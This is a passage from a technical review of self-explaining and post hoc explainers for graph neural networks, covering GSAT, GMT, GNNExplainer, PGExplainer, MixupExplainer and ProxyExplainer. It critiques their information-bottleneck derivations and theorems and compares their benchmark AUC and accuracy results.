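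This happens because the prior puts edges between 70% of all pairs of nodes on average, while real graphs are sparse. The bound on I(G;G_S) is still valid, since the same prior applies to every graph of a given size, but it is very loose. In a molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds, the 170 unbonded pairs add a constant of 205 nats, although the structure of a 20-atom graph can hold at most 190 ln 2, or 132 nats. The constant doesn't affect training, but as with VIBI, the value of the bound doesn't show how much information is left.

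After training, relevant edges should have scores near 1 and the rest near r = 0.7. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, likewise take r and 1 as the two values at which the scores saturate. Miao and colleagues stress that GSAT makes no assumption about the size of the subgraph, but in this state its penalty is proportional to the number of edges kept for certain, at 0.36 nats each. Its selections are therefore minimal in the number of edges, if at all, rather than in the information they carry.

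Unlike the connectivity loss, this penalty does not depend on where the edges are. In one experiment, the label was whether a graph contained two or three copies of a house-shaped motif, scattered over the graph. GSAT found the separate copies accurately.

Miao and colleagues set β to 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of edges, so the penalty is an average over edges. This avoids the difficulty that Sparse IB has at β = 1. If one bond out of 20 determines a binary label, the formula from that section puts the optimal odds of keeping it at 2²⁰ × 0.7/0.3, or about 2.4 million to one. Averaging also weakens the penalty on irrelevant edges, since lowering one edge's keep probability from 1 to 0.7 reduces the loss by only 0.018 nats. Training starts with r at 0.9 and lowers it by 0.1 every ten epochs until it reaches the chosen value.

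An edge with p = 0.7 is still kept most of the time, so the mask is a poor explanation. The user instead ranks the edges by p and looks at the top ones. GSAT doesn't determine how many to show, so the user has to choose that number, k, after training, whereas L2X needs it before training.

### What Theorem 4.1 guarantees

Miao and colleagues also prove a theorem, which they present as a guarantee that GSAT removes spurious correlations. Suppose that every graph G contains a subgraph G* with

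Y = f(G*) + ε,

where f is invertible and the noise ε is independent of G. Then, according to the theorem, G* maximises I(G_S;Y) − βI(G_S;G) for every β from 0 to 1.

The proof rewrites the objective as

(1 − β)I(G;Y) − (1 − β)I(G;Y|G_S) − βI(G;G_S|Y).

The selection does not affect the first term, and the other two can only lower the score, so a selection that makes both zero is optimal. I(G;Y|G_S) is the information the rest of the graph adds about the label once the selection is known. It is zero for G*, because the only remaining uncertainty about the label is noise. I(G;G_S|Y) is the information the selection adds about the graph once the label is known. The proof takes this to be zero as well, since G* = f⁻¹(Y − ε).

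Invertibility is a strong assumption because it allows only one motif per label. Solubility, which Miao and colleagues use to motivate GSAT, violates it because either -OH or -NH₂ can make a molecule soluble. Suppose that half of the molecules are insoluble and contain a chlorine atom, a quarter contain -OH and a quarter contain -NH₂. A selector that always returns the responsible atom or group retains 1.5 bits and scores 1 − 1.5β. A selector that returns the chlorine for insoluble molecules and nothing for soluble ones scores 1 − β, which is higher for every positive β.

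The second step of the proof also fails when there is label noise. Computing G* from Y − ε requires knowing ε, but the term conditions on Y alone. Suppose each graph contains one of two equally common motifs, and the label indicates which one but is flipped 10% of the time. The motif carries 1 bit about the graph and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the label, so it scores 0.531 − β. The empty subgraph scores 0, which is higher once β exceeds 0.531, although the theorem states that G* is optimal for β up to 1.

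Even below that value, always showing the motif may not be optimal if the selector can be random, as GSAT's is. At β = 0.5, it scores 0.031 bits, while showing the first motif 97% of the time and never showing the second scores 0.044 bits.

The theorem does hold when each class has exactly one motif and there is either no noise or noise so mild that the label still identifies the motif. In the noise-free case, the motif and the label determine each other, so selecting the motif attains the score (1 − β)H(Y) that Kolchinsky and colleagues found for Z = Y. But with two classes, showing the motif for one and nothing for the other gives exactly the same score.

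In this restricted setting, the motif scores better under the objective than a feature that is imperfectly correlated with the label. But the theorem applies to the exact objective. GSAT minimises a different penalty, which is largest when an edge is deleted, so the theorem does not guarantee what the trained selector will find.

### Recovering known motifs

The synthetic data set Spurious-Motif tests this directly. Each graph joins a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif alone determines which of three classes the graph belongs to. In the training data, each motif appears with its own base with probability b, and with each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. The test data pairs motifs and bases at random. At b = 0.9, the base provides 1.02 of the 1.58 bits in the training label, so the exact objective would still favour the motif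 for every β below 1.

In BA-2Motifs, the motif is a house or a five-node cycle attached to a random graph. Mutag contains molecules, and the correct explanation is their -NO₂ and -NH₂ groups. MNIST-75sp contains images of digits converted into graphs of small patches. On Mutag and MNIST-75sp, GSAT assigns probabilities to nodes, then multiplies the mask values of an edge's two endpoints to get the edge's mask value.

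The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), in percent. AUC is the chance that a random edge from the correct explanation ranks above a random other edge, so guessing scores 50. GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask are post hoc explainers. DIR is a self-explaining model that recombines parts of training graphs to find features whose link to the label is stable. The post hoc explainers, DIR and IB-subgraph all use GIN. PNA is a more expressive GNN than GIN, and GSAT* is GSAT started from a trained model. The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten random seeds, or five for IB-subgraph.

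| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5 | at b = 0.7 | at b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 ± 3.3 | 62.0 ± 5.5 | 59.0 ± 2.0 | 62.6 ± 1.4 | 62.3 ± 3.6 | 58.9 ± 1.9 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 ± 9.1 | 60.9 ± 17.1 | 69.3 ± 4.3 | 69.5 ± 5.6 | 72.3 ± 9.2 | 72.3 ± 2.9 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 ± 8.1 | 62.2 ± 9.0 | 73.1 ± 6.4 | 72.1 ± 5.6 | 73.1 ± 4.9 | 66.7 ± 7.0 |
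| IB-subgraph | 86.1 ± 28.4 | 91.0 ± 6.6 | 51.2 ± 5.1 | 57.3 ± 14.4 | 62.9 ± 15.6 | 47.3 ± 13.4 |
| DIR | 82.8 ± 11.0 | 64.4 ± 28.8 | 32.4 ± 9.4 | 78.2 ± 1.3 | 77.7 ± 1.2 | 49.1 ± 3.7 |
| GSAT, GIN | 98.7 ± 0.6 | 99.6 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 1.0 | 78.5 ± 3.1 | 74.1 ± 5.3 | 72.0 ± 4.4 |
| GSAT*, GIN | 97.4 ± 1.8 | 97.8 ± 0.9 | 83.7 ± 1.5 | 85.6 ± 2.6 | 85.6 ± 1.9 | 83.6 ± 2.6 |
| GSAT, PNA | 93.8 ± 3.9 | 99.1 ± 0.5 | 84.7 ± 1.1 | 83.3 ± 2.2 | 86.9 ± 4.1 | 88.7 ± 2.4 |
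| GSAT*, PNA | 89.0 ± 4.9 | 96.2 ± 2.1 | 88.5 ± 0.7 | 90.6 ± 1.5 | 89.8 ± 1.9 | 89.5 ± 1.8 |

On the first three data sets, GSAT with GIN clearly beats every rival, and its scores vary much less between seeds. Whether these benchmarks are good tests is a separate question. On Spurious-Motif, where the theorem is supposed to help, the same version does no better than the best rival. It ties with DIR at b = 0.5, trails DIR at 0.7 and matches PGExplainer at 0.9. The large gains there come with fine-tuning or with PNA, and the table includes no rivals that use PNA.

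AUC is also a poor measure of the top of the ranking, which is what a user sees. In a separate comparison on DIR's own network, between 42% and 52% of GSAT's five top-ranked edges belonged to the motif. This was about twice DIR's share, but about half the edges in a five-edge explanation would still be wrong.

GSAT trains much faster than IB-subgraph. On MolHiv, a set of molecules labelled by whether they block HIV replication, 100 epochs take about 15 minutes with GSAT and about 150 hours with IB-subgraph.

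### Accuracy, and what the predictor still uses

The next table gives test accuracy in percent, except for MolHiv, where it gives the AUC of the predicted label. Graph-SST2 contains sentences represented as graphs of words and labelled by sentiment.

| Model | MolHiv | Graph-SST2 | MNIST-75sp | Spurious-Motif at b = 0.5 | at b = 0.7 | at b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 76.7 | 82.7 | 95.7 | 39.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 |
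| GSAT, GIN | 76.5 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| GSAT*, GIN | 76.2 | 82.6 | 96.2 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| PNA | 78.9 | 79.9 | 87.2 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 61.4 |
| GSAT, PNA | 80.2 | 80.9 | 94.0 | 68.7 | 64.4 | 57.0 |
| GSAT*, PNA | 80.7 | 82.8 | 92.4 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 61.5 |

On datasets other than Spurious-Motif, GSAT barely reduces accuracy and sometimes improves it, which is unusual for a self-explaining model. GSAT probably loses less accuracy than Sparse IB did because its predictor still receives most of the graph.

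The accuracy on Spurious-Motif is harder to reconcile with the explanations. At b = 0.9, GSAT* with GIN ranks motif edges above other edges 84% of the time, but it classifies only 40% of test graphs correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. The motif fully determines the label, so a predictor that relied on the motif and could recognise it would be right nearly every time. Perhaps the two-layer GIN can't tell the three motifs apart. Otherwise it must be relying on the base, whose edges GSAT keeps with probability around 0.7. In that case, the highlighted motif shows what determines the label in the data but doesn't explain the model's predictions.

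GSAT* differs from GSAT in that it fine-tunes a pretrained GNN. Miao and colleagues first train an ordinary GNN on whole graphs, then use its weights to initialise the shared GNN and continue training with the full GSAT loss. Because this changes the weights, the resulting explanation applies to the fine-tuned model, not the original, although they describe the method as a way of interpreting a trained model. On Spurious-Motif, fine-tuning improves motif recovery with both networks, but with GIN it also loses most of GSAT's accuracy gain.

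Miao and colleagues also removed the penalty and the randomness in turn:

| Version | GIN, AUC, b = 0.5 | GIN, AUC, b = 0.9 | GIN, accuracy, b = 0.9 | PNA, AUC, b = 0.5 | PNA, AUC, b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 79.8 | 72.0 | 44.2 | 83.3 | 88.7 |
| no penalty | 66.0 | 66.3 | 49.8 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
| no randomness | 59.6 | 55.3 | 38.0 | 79.7 | 80.2 |
| neither | 63.4 | 66.2 | 42.3 | 78.7 | 79.9 |

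With GIN, using the penalty without the randomness is worse than using neither. This makes sense, because a fixed weight of 0.7 removes no information from the predictor's input, so the penalty only pulls the scores closer together. Both parts matter much less with PNA, where plain attention weights already reach about 80. The penalty's clearest benefit is stability. Without it, the standard deviation with GIN at b = 0.5 rises from 4 points to 11. Its effect on accuracy is doubtful, since with GIN at b = 0.9 the version without the penalty is more accurate, though by less than the spread between seeds.

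Another test replaced GSAT's penalty with one on the sum of the edge weights, which favours deleting edges. GSAT's penalty did consistently better on Spurious-Motif, and it worked best with r between 0.5 and 0.9. With r close to 0, GSAT also favours deletion, and its scores often fell or became more variable. Favouring randomness over deletion therefore seems to help in practice, even though this preference does not follow from the exact IB.

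### Averaging over sampled subgraphs: GMT

*How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) argues that GSAT should average the predictor's outputs over the distribution of subgraphs defined by its keep-probabilities. GSAT instead runs the predictor once on a single soft graph, with the probabilities as edge weights. The two methods give the same prediction if the predictor is linear in the edge weights, but a GNN with more than one round of message passing is nonlinear in them.

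For example, suppose a message travels along an edge and back, and the edge has p = 0.7 and the same mask value in both directions. In each sampled subgraph, the edge is either present for both steps or missing for both, so the message's average weight across samples is 0.7. In the soft graph, each step multiplies the message by 0.7, so its weight is 0.49. The predictor may therefore give the soft graph a label that few of the sampled subgraphs would get.

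Chen and colleagues propose counterfactual fidelity, which measures how much the prediction changes when random edge weights of similar average and spread replace the learned ones. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, a prediction averaged over sampled subgraphs changed two to three times as much as GSAT's. A low value is a bad sign, because the prediction then hardly depends on which edges the selector highlights. A high value is weaker evidence of a good selector, because one that merely encoded the label in its mask would also score well.

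Their remedy, GMT (graph multilinear net), has two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge weights in only one round of message passing and runs the other rounds on the unweighted graph. This restores linearity in the weights but lets messages pass freely along low-scoring edges in the other rounds, much as in IB-subgraph. GMT-sam samples many subgraphs and averages the predictions. It then freezes the selector and trains a new predictor on the soft graphs, so that later predictions need only one pass.

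The table compares the methods on Spurious-Motif with GIN. The first two rows are from Miao and colleagues, and the others are from Chen and colleagues, who reran GSAT.

| Method | AUC, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 | Accuracy, b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 78.5 | 74.1 | 72.0 | 52.7 | 49.1 | 44.2 |
| GSAT* | 85.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 46.6 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| GSAT, rerun | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 43.6 | 45.4 |
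| GMT-lin | 76.1 | 76.5 | 80.6 | 47.7 | 53.1 | 46.2 |
| GMT-sam | 85.5 | 84.7 | 73.5 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.8 |

GMT-sam improves on the rerun of GSAT by 8 to 12 points of AUC, but the rerun scored lower than the original, especially at b = 0.9, where it falls below PGExplainer's 72.3. The comparison also leaves out GSAT*, which recovers the motifs as well as GMT-sam at b = 0.5 and 0.7 and better at 0.9. With PNA, GSAT* does better at all three settings. Starting from a trained model therefore seems to help find the motif at least as much as averaging over subgraphs does.

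Nearly all of GMT-sam's accuracy advantage comes from retraining the predictor. Before retraining, GMT-sam scored 46.9%, 48.8% and 46.8% at the three settings, close to the rerun of GSAT. Retraining GSAT's predictor in the same way changed its accuracy by at most 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues argue that retraining helps GMT-sam because its selector has already removed the misleading signals, so a new predictor can learn from what is left. They may be right, but 56% is still far below the accuracy that the motif would allow.

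### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trained GSAT with GIN on BA-2Motifs and three sets of molecules. The AUC was between 90.7 and 99.3, which replicates the high recovery scores. The total weight left on the edges was 74% of the maximum on BA-2Motifs, and 64%, 57% and 44% on the three sets of molecules. SMGNN, a method with a size penalty, left only 20% on the last of these sets, Mutagenicity, with nearly the same AUC (98.1, against 99.0 for GSAT). GSAT ranks the edges well, but its raw mask is far from a small subgraph, as we would expect from the pull towards r.

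Tai and colleagues also ran GSAT on its own weighted graph to get a second explanation. The scores of motif edges barely changed, but those of some other edges changed considerably. The selector computes each score from node vectors, which depend on the weights of the surrounding edges, so an edge with no strong evidence of its own gets its score from its surroundings. They use this to clean up explanations by lowering each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed. On Benzene, one of the molecule sets, this raised GSAT's AUC from 90.7 to 92.2, and across methods it added only 4–6% to the computing time.

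Self-explaining GNNs can also give inconsistent explanations when trained with different random seeds. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report this in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* and attribute it to penalties too weak to remove redundant edges. Combining several trained models helps, but using five adds about 400% to the computation.

The least favourable results come from a test that does not use known motifs. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained GSAT normally, with settings chosen to encourage small explanations. They then restored various parts of the discarded graph to each explanation and rejected the explanation if any addition changed the prediction. A sufficient explanation should pass this test, although a restored fragment can also change the prediction because the resulting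 graph is unlike anything in the training data.

| Data | Accuracy | Explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| digit images (MNISTsp) | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| sentences (SST2P) | 84.0% | 0% |
| molecules (MUTAG) | 80.6% | 64.5% |

GSAT did well on the digits, where it picked out the digit itself. It passed on the sentences because it returned the entire graph every time, which is sufficient but explains nothing. On the molecules, it tended to highlight single atoms that carry little information about the class, rather than functional groups.

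This last result and the AUC of 99.6 that Miao and colleagues report on Mutag measure different things in different settings, so they need not conflict. Miao and colleagues tested only mutagenic molecules that contain -NO₂ or -NH₂, and their AUC measures only whether those groups rank above the other atoms and bonds. It doesn't measure whether the other atoms and bonds still affect the prediction, as they did in most of the molecules that Azzolin and colleagues tested.

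## GNNExplainer and PGExplainer: explaining a graph model already trained

Unlike GSAT, the post hoc explainers GNNExplainer and PGExplainer do not change the trained GNN. They look for a mask under which the GNN still gives its original prediction, so the GNN itself serves as the predictor.

### A mask for one graph

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, treat every explanation as a separate optimization problem. Each edge of the graph gets an adjustable number Mᵢⱼ, and σ(Mᵢⱼ), which lies between 0 and 1, is the edge's mask value. GNNExplainer runs the frozen GNN f on the weighted graph and adjusts the numbers by gradient descent to minimise

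−log f(ŷ | A ⊙ σ(M)) + a Σ σ(Mᵢⱼ) + b Σ H(σ(Mᵢⱼ)).

A lists the graph's edges, and ŷ is the label the GNN gave the whole graph. The first term keeps that label probable, the second penalizes size, and the third penalizes mask values near one half, where the entropy H is largest. A similar mask covers the nodes' features.

With the paper's size weight, a = 0.005, twenty useless edges at full weight add only 0.1 nats to the loss. Each explanation takes 100 to 300 optimization steps. GNNExplainer then removes low-value edges, using the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of a chosen size. On synthetic data, Ying and colleagues set that size to the size of the true motif, which a user would not know.

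The method is presented as maximising mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|G = G_S). Taken literally, this formula gives a high score to any subgraph that makes the GNN confident, whatever the label. If the GNN gives its original label a probability of 0.9 on one subgraph, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives the opposite label a probability of 0.99 on another, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so the second subgraph scores higher. The cross-entropy in the loss above avoids this because it depends on the probability of the original label.

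The derivation also replaces an average over random subgraphs with a single averaged graph, the same shortcut that GMT criticizes in GSAT. Ying and colleagues justify it with Jensen's inequality, assuming that the objective is convex, but concede that it is not convex for neural networks. Even if it were, the inequality would only make the value at the averaged graph no higher than the average, so reducing that value would not guarantee a lower average. The case for GNNExplainer therefore rests on experiments, in which Ying and colleagues report explanation accuracy 17.1% above the alternatives on average. The largest advantage, 43.0%, is on Tree-Grid, where the motif is a 3 × 3 grid attached to a tree.

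### One network for all graphs

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train a selector instead. Their PGExplainer takes the vectors zᵢ and zⱼ that the frozen GNN has computed for an edge's two endpoints and passes them to a small network:

ωᵢⱼ = MLP(zᵢ, zⱼ), with keep-probability σ(ωᵢⱼ).

To train its selector, PGExplainer samples a mask with the Gumbel-softmax relaxation, runs the frozen GNN on the masked graph, and computes the cross-entropy between the result and the GNN's prediction for the whole graph. The loss sums this cross-entropy over many graphs and adds size and entropy penalties. After training, explaining a new graph takes only one pass through the selector, which makes PGExplainer up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. Luo and colleagues also report a gain of up to 24.7% in AUC on graph classification.

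The paper defines the size penalty as the sum of the absolute values of ωᵢⱼ. Minimizing that sum would pull every keep-probability towards one half, since ω = 0 gives σ(ω) = 0.5. Luo and colleagues describe the term as a penalty on edge weights that makes the explanation sparse, so they presumably mean to sum the keep-probabilities instead.

Training an explainer across many graphs can also change which parts of a graph it selects as evidence. In one molecule that causes mutations, GNNExplainer picked out the carbon rings and part of an -NO₂ group, while PGExplainer picked out both -NO₂ groups. Luo and colleagues count the rings as a mistake because they are also common in harmless molecules, but Ying and colleagues count a ring as correct on the grounds that it is known to be mutagenic along with the groups. Neither judgement establishes whether this GNN used the ring.

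### The penalties as a compression term

Later papers describe both methods as IB methods. *MixupExplainer* (Zhang, Luo and Wei, 2023) writes their common objective as minimising I(G;G_S) − αI(G_S;Y), which is the objective used here with β = 1/α. *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Shirani and Luo, 2024) adds a limit on the expected number of edges. GSAT, by contrast, derives its loss directly from the IB.

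| Part of the objective | GSAT | GNNExplainer and PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| Y | true label | the GNN's own prediction |
| I(G_S;Y) | cross-entropy of a predictor in training | cross-entropy of the frozen GNN |
| I(G;G_S) | KL divergence from a prior rate | size penalty plus entropy penalty |

The prediction term fits the IB fairly well. The variational lower bound holds for any predictor, including a frozen one, but its gap is the average of KL(p(y|G_S)‖f(y|G_S)). GSAT can close that gap by improving its predictor. A post hoc explainer has to leave the GNN unchanged, so it may reject a subgraph that determines the label merely because the GNN predicts badly on that subgraph.

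The compression term fits less well. Expanding GSAT's penalty for one edge gives

KL(p‖r) = p ln[(1 − r)/r] − H(p) − ln(1 − r).

For a prior rate r below one half, this is a size penalty minus an entropy term. With r = 0.1, keeping an edge with certainty adds 2.2 nats compared with dropping it, while uncertainty about an edge subtracts up to 0.69 nats. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer add the entropy instead of subtracting it as the IB bound does. They penalize randomness because people want to see a definite subgraph, so their masks should be easier to read than GSAT's in that respect.

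If every mask value is 0 or 1, the entropy is zero and both penalties reduce to a count of edges. So if these explanations are minimal, they are minimal in the number of edges. For GNNExplainer, the information-bottleneck interpretation is also only an analogy, because the method optimizes a mask for one fixed graph, and a graph that cannot vary has no information for the mask to retain.

### The single-projection argument

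Miao and colleagues call post hoc methods suboptimal because these methods train the predictor and the selector separately. Training the GNN finds the best predictor with no limit on information. Fitting a selector to it is then a single projection onto the space that respects the limit, chosen to lose as little predictive information as possible. The best selector and predictor in that space may be a different pair.

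They tested the consequences with ten random seeds on BA-2Motifs and Mutag, using GNNs with about 100% and 90% accuracy respectively. On BA-2Motifs, GNNExplainer's training loss stayed high and its explanations were poor. On Mutag, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good subgraphs in the first 5 to 10 epochs, while their loss was still high. After that, the loss fell and the subgraphs became much worse. This may be why the original papers on these methods recommend training for only a few epochs, but someone who doesn't already know the right motif can't tell when to stop.

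Miao and colleagues blame overfitting, since a graph contains enough irrelevant detail to identify it, and a selector can exploit details that happen to accompany the label in the training set. This is plausible, but there are two other possible explanations. The GNN may have relied on something other than the known groups, in which case better training would move the selection away from them, or the selector may have found odd fragments that trigger the right output. The loss on new graphs would help distinguish overfitting from the other two explanations, because overfitting would leave it high.

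The more basic reply is still that a jointly trained model is not the one the user asked about. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Non-parametric Subgraph Matching*, likewise hold that an explanation should target the information a particular GNN has learned, not the information the task requires. If a GNN has learned to recognise mutagens by an irrelevant ring, its explanation should show the ring.

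For the same reason, the dependence of post hoc explanations on the pretrained GNN is not necessarily a fault. Miao and colleagues gave the explainers a GNN trained from a different seed in each run, and two GNNs may use different evidence. On Mutag, GNNExplainer's AUC then had a standard deviation of 5.5 points. The standard deviation was 0.2 points in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, who seem to have explained the same GNN in all ten runs, so most of GNNExplainer's variation probably comes from the GNNs. PGExplainer's standard deviation was still 8.4 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which is harder to excuse, because explanations of the same prediction by the same model should not conflict.

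### A frozen model on unfamiliar subgraphs

The reply does not remove the gap in the prediction term, because the GNN was trained on whole graphs and the explainer runs it on fragments. The MUTAG data used here has 4,337 molecules, averaging about 30 atoms and 31 bonds each, whereas an -NO₂ group by itself has two bonds. Zhang and colleagues compared the GNN's vectors for whole graphs with its vectors for their true motifs. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was 0.78 on MUTAG and 0.58 on BA-2Motifs.

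This distribution shift can make an explainer select a worse explanation. Suppose a motif determines the label, but the GNN gives that label a probability of only 0.5 when it receives the motif alone, so the cross-entropy is 0.69 nats. If adding ten irrelevant edges makes the input resemble the training graphs more closely and raises the probability to 0.9, the cross-entropy falls to 0.11 nats. The extra edges add a penalty of only 0.05 nats at GNNExplainer's size weight, so the larger selection has the lower total loss.

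As a partial remedy, GNNExplainer fills masked node features with values sampled from the data, because zero can be a meaningful value. Edges are harder to fill in, since a plausible substitute has to fit the rest of the graph.

### Mixing in the rest of another graph

MixupExplainer, the method of Zhang and colleagues, borrows the missing surroundings. It takes the selected part of graph a, draws another graph b at random, removes b's own selected part, and joins what is left to the selection from a. The frozen GNN should give the mixed graph the same label as a. With masks M and edge matrices A, the mixed edge weights are

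λM_a + (A_b − λM_b),

where λ is 1 by default. A few random edges connect the two parts.

The IB objective allows this mixing, because adding material that carries no further information about the label leaves H(Y|G_S) unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also prove that mixed graphs are at least as close in distribution to the original graphs as bare explanations are. But the proof assumes that the motif and its surroundings are independent, and that the selector has already found the right motif. The second assumption can fail early in training, when the leftover part of b may still contain b's motif, which can indicate the opposite label.

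The implementation departs further from the theorem. When graphs have different nodes, the mixture includes the nodes of both, so a mixed molecule has about twice the usual number of atoms, many with weak bonds or none. The random edges connecting the two graphs may not make chemical sense either. Even so, mixing raised the average cosine similarity to 0.85 on MUTAG and 0.90 on BA-2Motifs.

The table gives the AUC for recovering the known motifs, in percent, before and after adding mixing to each explainer.

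| Data set | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 88.4 → 89.0 | 99.9 → 99.9 |
| BA-Community | 68.2 → 78.8 | 82.9 → 95.5 |
| Tree-Circles | 68.3 → 69.0 | 76.2 → 77.4 |
| Tree-Grid | 37.9 → 50.1 | 67.9 → 71.2 |
| BA-2Motifs | 66.0 → 86.9 | 67.9 → 92.0 |
| MUTAG | 53.9 → 61.2 | 84.3 → 87.1 |

Mixing never hurt, and the gains were larger on the data sets where it reduced the shift more. But PGExplainer's gain of 2.8 points on MUTAG is well within its spread between runs. The large gain on BA-2Motifs starts from a low baseline, below the 84.6 that PGExplainer scored there in experiments by Miao and colleagues, who used a different GNN. On Tree-Grid, where Ying and colleagues reported their largest advantage, GNNExplainer ranked the motif's edges worse than chance without mixing and no better than chance with it.

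It is also unclear whether exchanging motifs produces the gains. The best λ on BA-2Motifs was 0.1, which gives edges selected from graph a a weight of at most 0.1, while those selected from graph b keep at least 0.9. The mixture is mostly graph b with its motif almost intact, which is far from what the theorem describes.

### Generating a stand-in

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, object to the independence assumption, which real molecules may not satisfy. Their ProxyExplainer takes the selected subgraph's surroundings from the same graph but alters them. An autoencoder reconstructs the selected subgraph, while a variational autoencoder compresses the rest of the graph into noisy vectors and generates a variation of it. ProxyExplainer adds the two outputs to form the proxy graph, from which the frozen GNN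 makes its prediction.

The generator learns to make proxies that resemble the original graph. The selector learns to preserve the GNN's prediction, and its compression term is GSAT's KL divergence from a prior rate. Training alternates between the two, updating the generator several times for each selector update.

ProxyExplainer had the highest average AUC on every data set in the paper:

| Data set | PGExplainer | MixupExplainer | ProxyExplainer |
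|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 83.2 | 86.3 | 97.7 |
| Benzene | 79.3 | 61.1 | 84.5 |
| Alkane-Carbonyl | 66.0 | 81.1 | 93.4 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | 70.2 | 70.6 | 75.8 |
| BA-2Motifs | 73.4 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| BA-3Motifs | 79.6 | 85.9 | 96.0 |

On Benzene, mixing made PGExplainer much worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the independence assumption. They also measured how far graph statistics, such as the number of neighbours per node, were from those of the original graphs. On MUTAG, the total distance was 1.03 for the true motifs, 0.81 for PGExplainer's selections and 0.32 for the proxies, so the generator reduces the shift. The highest-ranked edges are less accurate than the AUC suggests. Average precision, which depends more on those edges, was 75.6% on MUTAG, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points.

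Using the rest of the same graph creates a new problem. If the selector misses the -NO₂ group, the generator can copy it from the discarded part into the proxy, and the GNN then gives the right label even though the selection lacks the evidence. A perfect generator would reproduce the original graph from any selection, so the prediction term would no longer favour one subgraph over another. Chen and colleagues require the proxy to carry the same label information as the selection, but they enforce this only by perturbing the discarded part. The noise must therefore be strong enough to destroy a missed motif but weak enough to keep the graph realistic. The AUC results indicate that training reached a workable balance on these data sets.

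### Replacing whole structures

Soft masks cause problems for both repairs. If b's mask gives a motif edge a value of 0.7, MixupExplainer leaves that edge in the mixture at weight 0.3. The 2020 survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* describes a related danger it calls "introduced evidence," in which a fractional value may itself add new meaning or noise to the graph.

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Soft Masks*, argue that soft masks can never fully remove irrelevant information, which then leaks into the mixed graph. Their explainer, HPME, extracts a discrete subgraph using graph pooling, which reduces a graph to fewer nodes. It bounds information capacity to compress what is irrelevant to the label, then builds its mixed graphs by replacing whole structures instead of adding edge weights. This addresses the leftover 0.3, but helps only if HPME selects the right subgraph.

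Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists AUCs for HPME (Yin and colleagues) of 97.1 on BA-2Motifs, 86.1 on Benzene, 94.4 on Alkane-Carbonyl and 80.7 on Fluoride-Carbonyl. These are 1.0 to 4.9 points above ProxyExplainer's scores in the table. That lead is uncertain because the scores come from separate experiments and ProxyExplainer's standard deviation on Fluoride-Carbonyl is 6.8 points. HPME's lead over MixupExplainer (Zhang and colleagues) is clearer. On a synthetic task with house and grid motifs, the site lists 97.9 for HPME and 80.4 for MixupExplainer.

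*MPGE* (2026), an explainer for molecules, also learns a continuous ranking of edges but evaluates the final hard subgraph as the explanation. This is the sensible choice, since that subgraph is what the user sees.

*NICE* (2026) attributes the shift to the masking operation itself. Lowering an edge's weight shrinks the message that passes along it. If all four of a node's incoming messages are halved, the node receives half the usual sum, an input that may be rare in training. NICE instead corrupts the messages with noise without reducing their scale, finds how much of each message the GNN needs restored, and converts these amounts into importance scores. IBA uses noise in much the same way inside image networks.

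### Several motifs for one label

Better surroundings do not help if the selector uses too little of the graph to choose between motifs. Huang and colleagues call an explainer r-local if its decision about each node depends only on the part of the graph within r steps of that node. They prove that PGExplainer is ℓ-local for a GNN with ℓ layers. This holds because PGExplainer scores an edge from its endpoints' vectors, and ℓ rounds of message passing carry information at most ℓ steps.

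Their theorem concerns labels that are positive whenever at least one of several motifs is present, as with -NO₂ and -NH₂ in MUTAG. They assume that the motifs occur independently, lie more than r steps apart, and sit in an otherwise random graph. Under these conditions, no local explainer is optimal for an objective that combines I(G;G_S) with the frozen GNN's cross-entropy. (They prefer this objective to the exact IB because the latter allows a selector to encode the label.)

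For example, suppose two motifs each have m edges and appear independently in half of the graphs. A selector with access to the whole graph can select just one motif when both are present, averaging 0.75m edges without losing any information about the label. A local selector has no information about whether the other motif is present. If it always selects both, it averages m edges, a third more than necessary, and if it always leaves one out, it selects nothing in graphs that contain only that one. The excess shrinks when the motifs rarely occur together. If each appears in 10% of graphs, selecting both averages 0.2m edges, compared with 0.19m for the selector with access to the whole graph.

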